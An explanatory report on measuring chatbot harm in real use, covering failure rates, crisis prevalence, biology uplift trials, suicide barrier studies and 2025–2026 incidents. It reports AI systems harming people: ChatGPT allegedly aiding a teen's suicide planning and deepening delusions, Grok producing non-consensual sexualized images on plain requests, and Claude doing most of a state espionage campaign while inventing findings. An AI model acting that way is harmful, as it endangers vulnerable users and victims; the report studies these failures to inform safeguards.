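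A rate of 0.02% means 200,000 bad replies per billion turns. If the drop from 0.03% to 0.02% is real, it prevents 100,000 bad replies per billion turns, though few users would notice.

However, 200,000 bad replies could harm fewer than 200,000 people. The replies could go to 200,000 people once each or to 2,000 people 100 times each, and the second case might be far more dangerous for the people involved. Many users will ignore a bad reply, and ChatGPT's filters would block some before anyone saw them.

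The overall rate also doesn't show how often the model fails the people who most need a good answer. If 1% of all turns concern mental health, an overall rate of 0.02% means the model fails in 2% of those turns, and if only 0.1% do, it fails in 20%.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's shift from testing hard cases toward measuring real traffic. He does not much mind if someone can jailbreak a model into making hateful statements, as long as such output is rare in practice. That tolerance makes sense for hateful text but not for help with a biological weapon.

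The model safety section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports scores on hard cases but no similar forecast. OpenAI did simulate more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How many users are in crisis

The number of people in danger matters as much as the failure rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show possible signs of each of three problems. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users above one billion, so the last column of the table applies these shares to one billion users.

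| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, if the shares still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The share of messages about suicide also includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The shares date from October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) updated the user total but not the shares.

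Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total for signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 1.5 million, if the same people showed them every week, to 78 million, if they were different people each week.

These are estimates of how many people may be in distress, not of how many ChatGPT harmed. They are also very sensitive to detection errors. If the true rate is 0.01%, a system that wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000 would double the estimate. Human reviewers can check only a small share of the flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

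A failure rate that is low across all conversations can be much higher for people at risk. Between August and November 2025, Williams and colleagues found self-harm violations in 5.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5. OpenAI's October estimate implies that 50 of every 100,000 ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If every violation was a reply to one of those messages, GPT-5 failed on about 11% of them. This estimate is rough, because the violation rate covers only GPT-5's Thinking version and some violations probably occurred in other conversations.

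The same calculation gives an impossible answer for psychosis and mania. The forecast was that 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns would break the mental health rules, which is twice the share of messages OpenAI had linked to these conditions. A model can't mishandle more of these messages than it receives, so either the definitions differ, users' behavior changed between the two estimates, or at least one of the classifiers makes many mistakes.

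### When tests and real traffic disagree

The October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut failures on OpenAI's hard mental health cases by about 90%. OpenAI estimates that it cut failures by 65% in difficult mental health conversations from real traffic. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the subject. These comparisons use different baselines and standards, so the percentages need not match, but the 90% figure probably overstates how much users benefited.

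Simulated conversations and real use gave different results for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of Sol's replies broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. But when OpenAI tried Sol with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm.

The simulated users may be much harder to handle than real ones, in which case the update did little harm. The trial may instead have been too small. At the self-harm violation rate measured for GPT-5.4, 3.7 per 100,000, a trial of 100,000 turns would contain about four violations, too few to tell a moderate increase from chance. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy and keep monitoring after launch.

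### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

A reply can hurt someone without breaking an obvious rule. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases in which Claude might undermine a person's own judgment. A small model first removed conversations where this was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to Claude, or let it make personal decisions for them.

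About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

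The rates differ widely by topic. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The overall rate would therefore fall if Claude attracted many more programmers, even if its answers about relationships stayed the same.

These ratings describe potential harm. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people won't tell Claude what happened afterward.

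The number of severe cases depends heavily on where the rating model sets the threshold between moderate and severe. Over 95% of its ratings matched human ratings or were off by one level. But a moderate risk of false beliefs was about five times as common as a severe one. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, these mistakes would make up about half of the reported severe cases.

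Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A developer who relied on complaints would miss many of these conversations, and one who trained models to earn good ratings might make the problem worse. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but not when they had adopted false beliefs.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether this reflects changes in its models, its users or what people choose to rate. It notes that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss such patterns.

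Anthropic's rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts replies. If harmful replies occurred independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one.

### Attacks among ordinary conversations

Neither company's research shows how many people attack a chatbot in real use. Sharma and colleagues excluded users with malicious intent. OpenAI counts harmful replies whether or not the user was trying to get around the safeguards, so its rates combine ordinary failures with successful jailbreaks and only approximate default harm rates.

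We can't infer the number of jailbreak attempts from the number of harmful replies alone. GPT-5.4 helped with violent or non-violent crime in about 27 of every 100,000 turns. If all of these were jailbreaks and 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed, users made about 540 attempts per 100,000 turns. If nine in ten were instead plain requests that the model failed to refuse, users made about 54 jailbreak attempts.

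Researchers could count jailbreak attempts in public logs such as WildChat by searching for known jailbreaks and having a grader look for new ones. The count would probably measure casual misuse better than determined attacks, because free access may have attracted people who wanted to experiment, while anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to avoid a chatbot whose conversations would be published.

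### People and events missing from the samples

OpenAI studies only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People who feel ashamed or have something to hide may be more likely to opt out or use a temporary chat. If so, the measured rates could be too low for both personal crises and misuse. The rates also don't measure how the same model behaves in other companies' apps.

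Simulation is especially weak at predicting attacks on a new model. The old conversations contain attacks that people tried on the old model, and the simulated user can't change tactics when an attack fails. Replaying those conversations would miss a universal jailbreak discovered a week after the new model's release. A more capable model may also attract new kinds of requests.

Some events are too rare to appear in a sample. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a billion messages, something just below that threshold would happen almost 5,000 times. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no example, yet about 100 would occur in a billion conversations. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests to look for such failures.

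## Studies of people who meet a barrier they could get around

Adversarial tests don't show how many people would give up when a safeguard gets in their way. Studies of people can help, but most of the studies that measure this come from outside AI.

### Novices using AI for biology

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices with biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between using AI and using the internet alone, and the other 47 stayed in one condition. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

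AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this a 4.16-fold improvement, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information, even though the models had their safeguards on. They did not ask participants this directly. The figure is the share whose written notes contained no complaint about safeguards, as judged by a language model. Participants were instructed to note when the AI had been unhelpful, so anyone who was seriously obstructed would probably have mentioned it. However, the language model's labels seem unreliable, because it found mentions of AI refusals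 almost as often in the notes of participants without AI (22%) as in the notes of those with it (25%).

The lack of complaints also doesn't prove that the safeguards failed. Many questions concerned general laboratory technique, which the models may be meant to answer, and a participant who met a refusal could switch to another model at once. When Zhang and colleagues tested four models without a human on one long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. This task was also the only one of the eight tests on which novices with AI did no better than novices without it (53% against 58%). Refusals may have contributed, but Zhang and colleagues think the main reason is that every participant received the key scientific paper.

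AI helped much less in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants used non-dangerous materials to practice skills that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

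People with AI did get further on average. More people completed the step with AI than without it for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so the result gives a rough upper limit on what classifiers could have prevented. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, blocking all its help would prevent about 30% of successes, or about 60% if AI's effect is at the top of the plausible range. These figures are a poor guide to current risk because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and because today's models are far more capable.

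Both teams recruited people who were willing to do hard, unfamiliar work for hourly pay. Hong's participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, and some of Zhang's had already tested language models. They all had permission to ask alarming questions and no reason to fear a ban or the police. The trials therefore help estimate what a persistent novice can do, but not how many members of the public would give up after one refusal. A real attacker might be more committed than a paid participant, but would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which Hong's team did for its participants.

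Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may hinder a misuser more than a refusal would, because someone who is refused knows to try elsewhere. They give no figures for this. A developer who adopted the idea would also mislead every legitimate researcher the model misclassified as a misuser.

### Warnings about illegal searches

The pornography site Pornhub has tried a barrier closer to a chatbot's refusal. From February 2021, UK users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning and a referral to an anonymous support service. In March 2022, the site added a simple chatbot with scripted replies. Users could ignore both and search again within seconds. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) examined data from the site and the support service, covering about 4.4 million warnings.

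In one year, about 2.2 million sessions included at least one warning, and almost 82% of these included only one. Scanlan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that most people stopped after one warning. In 5,637 sessions, users kept searching despite repeated warnings.

That may be true, but they had no data from before the warnings began, and many people might have made only one such search anyway. Some had typed an ambiguous word and had little reason to repeat it. The study also counted sessions rather than people, so someone who closed a private browser window and came back would count as two sessions with one warning each. Others may have gone to a different site, which the researchers couldn't see.

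Changes over time are somewhat better evidence. In July 2021, when the site had only the warning, 0.101% of searches triggered it. A year later, after the site had added the chatbot, the share was 0.080%, about a fifth lower. In July 2023, when the site switched the chatbot off for four weeks, the share was 0.0875%. A steady decline in interest would not explain that rise, but the site had also changed the wording of the warning that May and June. After the chatbot returned in August, the share did not differ significantly from its level in the warning-only period, although this comparison covers only a few weeks. Users may also have learned which words to avoid. A modest deterrent effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

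Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. The researchers could link only 68 of the support service's calls and chats to the project. Interest also declined, most sharply after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message. Crisis banners in chatbots could lose their effect in the same way.

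### Restricting access to means of suicide

Suicide prevention researchers have studied substitution more thoroughly. When a bridge where many people have died gets a barrier, the worry is that people will go somewhere else. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined before-and-after studies from high-income countries, most of them about bridges. The table shows its results for sites where restricting access was the only measure.

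| Suicides | Change after the restriction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | −91% | −96% to −79% |
| At nearby sites of the same type | −1% | −28% to +38% |
| At other sites of a different or unspecified type | +19% | −10% to +58% |
| By the same method at any site | −23% | −35% to −8% |
| By other methods | +4% | −10% to +22% |
| All suicides | −3% | −17% to +14% |

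Suicides by the same method fell by 23%, which would not have happened if everyone had moved to another bridge. Frequently used locations account for about 1% of all suicides, according to an Australian study that Too and colleagues cite. Where that share applies, preventing nine in ten of these deaths would lower the total by only 0.9%, far too little to detect here. The figure for all suicides therefore shows neither that barriers reduce the total nor that everyone switched to other means.

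Some people who meet a barrier probably do go elsewhere. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 20 earlier reviews, one of which found a 44% rise in suicides at nearby sites. The 86% fall at the protected sites outweighed that rise.

Another possible explanation for the drop in deaths is that authorities build barriers after unusually bad years, when deaths would have fallen anyway. This is less convincing as a full explanation because, according to *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*, suicides rose fivefold after the removal of a barrier from one bridge in Auckland, New Zealand.

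Smaller packs of painkillers are more like a partial safeguard, because they slow people down but leave the medicine on sale. The UK limited paracetamol pack sizes in 1998. Steeg and colleagues report that hospital admissions for self-poisoning then fell by between 11% and 31% in five of six studies, but that the evidence on deaths was mixed.

The dispute over whether the rules reduced deaths shows how hard it is to identify a cause. Average deaths in England and Wales fell by 27%, from 212 a year in the six years before the rules to 154 a year in the six years after. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* compared this drop with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the rules had caused it. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) discuss this finding in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce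 Suicides?*

Other work is more favorable to the rules. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* cites a 61% reduction in deaths and liver transplants from 1998 to 2009, but adds that Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the benefits reported for England and Wales did not appear in Scotland.

These measures probably help people most when their crisis is short. *The “Suicide Guard Rail”*, a study of barriers in hospitals, describes such restrictions as aimed mainly at impulsive acts and temporary crises. The Australian study *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses but considers them unlikely to prevent repeated ones. It recommends better aftercare for those.

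The strength of the restriction also matters. In the better studies that Steeg and colleagues summarize, total suicide rates fell by 7% to 45% in countries that banned highly hazardous pesticides. Rules that only made pesticides harder to get have much weaker support, because the one sufficiently large study found no reduction in self-poisoning. Substitution was more common after household gas was made less toxic, with suicides by other methods rising in eight of 13 countries. Other social changes could partly explain any of these results, and Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

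### How far the results apply to chatbots

A bridge barrier gives a person time, during which the crisis may pass or someone may step in. A chatbot's refusal may delay them by only a few seconds, since they can reword the request or open another chatbot, so we shouldn't expect anything like a 91% reduction from a refusal. The Pornhub warnings are a closer parallel because they were as easy to get around as a refusal, but the evidence that they stopped people is much weaker.

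The share of people who give up after each refusal matters most. Suppose a chatbot refuses a harmful request and each further try has a 5% chance of success. With the same safeguard and attack success rate, only about 5% of people ever succeed if half give up after each refusal, but 31% succeed if a tenth give up each time, and 83% if one in a hundred does.

Chatbots may have one advantage over the Pornhub warnings, because someone logged in under their own name may be more afraid of being caught. Some people who called the support service feared that they were on a watch list or would go to jail, which suggests that this fear accounted for part of the warnings' effect. The same fear could make a person in crisis stop talking, so a developer would not want every safeguard to rely on it.

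A vulnerable user may get around a safeguard just by declining the help it offers. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each recommendation to seek outside help. The researchers counted how many times the user declined before each chatbot stopped recommending help. The least persistent group included all four Claude models, some of which stopped almost immediately. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent. The study did not involve real users, and repeating a referral that someone has just declined might drive them away. But a test that checks only whether the first reply mentions a helpline would miss the difference between these chatbots.

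Developers could directly measure how often people give up after a refusal. A classifier that blocks requests above a certain risk score will block some requests and allow others that are almost identical but score just below the threshold. A developer could compare what people do after sending each kind, and so estimate how often a refusal leads someone to reword the request, change the subject or leave. Researchers would need volunteers who agreed to share their activity across several services to find out whether those who left went to another company's chatbot.

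## Incidents: who was harmed and who obtained harmful help

The table lists the main cases from 2025 and 2026 in which people were harmed or got help with causing harm. It sorts them by who was involved and how much effort they put into getting past safeguards. The last column gives the change that would probably have mattered most.

| Case | Who used the system | Effort to get past safeguards | What would have mattered most |
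|---|---|---|---|
| Death of Adam Raine, ChatGPT | Vulnerable user | Some, over months | A better default, especially in long conversations |
| Death of Mathias Habib, ChatGPT | Vulnerable user | None reported | A better default |
| Death after advice on epilepsy medicine, ChatGPT | Vulnerable user | None reported | A better default |
| Sexualized images of real people, Grok | Mostly casual misusers | None needed | A better default |
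| Chinese espionage campaign, Claude | Determined attackers | High | A lower ceiling and faster detection |
| Russian and Iranian propaganda, ChatGPT | Determined attackers | High, but mostly outside ChatGPT | Account bans, to a limited extent |
| Cyberattacks with open models or resold access | Attackers of varying skill | Often little | Better security at the targets |

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco County Superior Court (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarizes their account. Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, then began talking to it about his life. His parents allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025 and helping him plan his death by April.

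ChatGPT suggested a helpline to Adam "again and again", according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), but he got past its safeguards. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company counted more than 100 occasions when ChatGPT directed him to seek help. OpenAI also points out that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. Storyboard18 reports that the company argues he broke its terms of use, which forbid bypassing safety measures.

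The family calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It has since also alleged that OpenAI weakened its own rules by replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to stay in the conversation. OpenAI could defend that change because a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, but a model that stays in the conversation has many more chances to say something harmful.

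The argument about terms of use may affect legal responsibility, but it has little bearing on whether the safeguard was good enough, because Adam was the kind of user it was meant to protect. A safeguard for teenagers in crisis has to withstand whatever a determined but unskilled teenager will try over nine months. That standard is higher than behaving well on the first request, but far lower than resisting a professional tester.

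A failure like this could also go unnoticed, because an evaluator who checked each reply for a helpline would have recorded the more than 100 referrals as successes. The family says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged over 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT used the word 1,275 times. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but if they are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger and no sufficient response followed. A system that brought in a parent or a trained reviewer after the tenth flag would have acted before 95% of the flags occurred.

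OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in a blog post on the day of the lawsuit. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's statement that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly names a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules. Tests now check long conversations for this kind of failure.

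Nobody can know whether a better default would have saved him. He might have found the same information elsewhere, and his earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to say what caused his death. But those thoughts don't make the failure less serious, because people already at risk are more likely to act on a bad reply.

### Other vulnerable users

By December 1, 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, where the Raines had sued, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* says the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

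One of the plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families in such cases, announced the suit in October. Habib told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe someone with his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived, in three sessions.

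If that account is accurate, a stronger defense against jailbreaks would not have helped, because no jailbreak was used. A filter for self-harm methods would also have found little to block in a discussion of Greek philosophy. The model would have had to detect where the conversation was heading without assuming that every teenager who asks about Aristotle is at risk. This is hard, and a developer who did it badly would cause a lot of over-refusal.

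In a simpler case, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. She died in 2026. A user has no need to disguise a request like that, and telling her to see her doctor before changing her dose would have been an easy default.

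Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit brought by a user rather than a bereaved relative. The plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt, says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it deepened them and encouraged the attempt. Such claims are multiplying. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in a single week in October 2026.

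All of these are allegations, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst passages from long chat histories. Some also concern old models. Adam Raine, for example, died before OpenAI's October 2025 mental health update. But the woman with epilepsy died in 2026, so the update did not end lawsuits over deaths.

### The Grok images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to alter photos of real women and children, for example by putting them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts. It also found that simple, direct requests worked, so users did not have to circumvent anything.

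This makes most of the people involved casual misusers, who got what they wanted with one sentence.

Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 in the nine days before. Two AI models sorted a sample of 525,000 images, and reporters checked some of the results by hand. From this sample, Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women.

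The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, got a higher figure because it also counted men and children. It classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, which implies about 3 million over 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that this estimate was based on a total of 4.6 million images. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

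Both totals depend on what counts as sexualized. The center counted images of people in swimwear, and some images probably showed people who had asked for them, as Musk had. If only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed real people who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

Demand changed on December 31, but Grok had been producing such images before then, so the 14-fold rise does not measure the effect of removing a safeguard. A missing default safeguard may therefore do limited harm for months and then a great deal within days, once a celebrity or a trend shows people what they can do.

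Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. In one of its risk reports, X had described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. X seems to have been thinking about people who work to evade detection, but the actual failure did not require such people.

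### What happened after X restricted Grok

X acted in two steps, which together make a rough natural experiment because researchers can compare behavior before and after changes they did not control. Around January 9, X limited image generation on its site to paying subscribers. In the middle of the month, it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing, a restriction that, according to DW, also applied to paying users.

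Conger and colleagues report that output fell after the first step. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. If those users kept making images at the same rate and few others subscribed, the total would have fallen by about 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from around half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Together, these figures imply a drop of about 96% in such images on X.

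That percentage is only a rough guide, because nobody has published a full count for the later period and other things changed besides the restrictions. Users may have tired of the joke. Musk had warned on January 3 of consequences for people who made illegal content, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12, and several governments opened investigations. The fall in minimal attire also came just before X announced its second restriction, so either X had already quietly tightened the filters or users had begun to ask for other things.

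A comparison between chatbots avoids some of these problems. In the second half of January, nine Reuters reporters sent Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. This fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined them all.

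The demand, the photos and the wording were the same, so the difference came from the products. Sufficiently skilled users can defeat the rival systems' safeguards too. Those safeguards still had value here, because a user who wants to embarrass a colleague with one sentence gets an image from Grok and a refusal from the others.

The Reuters result also shows how narrow X's fix was. Grok's public account had largely stopped producing sexual images, but Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that even the subscription rule did not cover the separate Grok app. Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images privately in the app and on Grok's website. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were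 still on Grok's platform. Visible harm on X fell sharply, but the total harm, including that from private images, is unknown.

Privately made images matter less for immediate public exposure than images posted on X, where a victim's followers could see the picture within seconds, directly below her own post. Someone who makes an image privately has to share it before anyone else sees it, and some people won't. But private images matter just as much when a classmate or former partner intends to share them, because sharing is easy.

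### Did people go elsewhere?

Software for undressing people in photos existed long before January 2026, so anyone Grok refused had other options, but the scale of the earlier trade suggests that most people had not bothered to use them. Conger and colleagues mention that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images in nine days. The numbers are not equivalent, because a video takes more work and was generally more explicit, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the abuse happened because Grok was easy to use.

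More committed users do seem to move elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in spring 2025, when the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate images published without consent. The researchers estimated what would have happened without the law using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of comparison series chosen to resemble the one under study. The board's section for adult requests received about 3,300 more posts on average than the estimate. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% were requests for sexual images of real people.

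The study attributes the rise to the law, but other events that spring, including the closure of Mr. Deepfakes, may also have contributed. The section was also below its synthetic control beforehand, so the match was imperfect. The people who post there had already sought out a specialist forum, so they are a poor guide to what the average Grok user did after a refusal.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

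Since December 2, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the November 2025 proposal did not include the ban, and national governments added it in March 2026. The Grok episode happened between those two dates.

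*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the ban's wording, which bears closely on partial safeguards. A provider breaks the law if its system's purpose is to make such material. It can also break the law unintentionally, if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

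This is mainly a requirement for a good default. The law covers foreseeable misuse, which clearly includes a plain request to undress someone in a photo. It seems to exempt a provider whose system produces such images only after someone has substantially modified it, as a skilled user of an open-weight model could. Jailbreaks fall between these cases. They require no technical modification, and a provider can foresee that people will try them, so a court may have to decide how much resistance counts as reliable prevention. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the measures that could satisfy the law.

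Rules about safeguards work best on companies that want to operate legally. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the biggest nudification sites still online on the day the ban began. Millions of people in the EU visit such sites, and outsiders can't verify any safeguards the sites have. Because these sites exist to produce harmful images, regulators will need to block or close them.

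### Determined attackers

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities.

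Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If human labor was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns, which is an upper estimate of the uplift. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so people had to check the results, and the group mostly used standard hacking tools that were already available. Anthropic also could not observe how many of the targets the group would have breached without Claude.

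The group needed sustained help from a capable model, so a lower limit on the help attackers could get would have made a difference here, as would earlier detection. Better behavior toward ordinary users would not have helped. The safeguards failed to prevent the first intrusions, but monitoring and bans ended the group's use of those accounts, which has some value if the campaign would otherwise have continued for months.

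The influence campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 depended much less on AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) describes both. Russian operators set up a sham research center in Latin America, where local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks, and officials had to deny some of the resulting claims. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed close to 100 articles under their names in around a dozen outlets. The social media comments they generated got little attention.

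The successful parts of the operation relied on people, institutions and editors who accepted the articles. ChatGPT probably saved the operators time and improved their language, but stricter refusals would mostly have affected legitimate writers, who make similar requests. Bans were a more suitable safeguard, but a group that can staff a research center can presumably open new accounts or run an open model that writes well enough.

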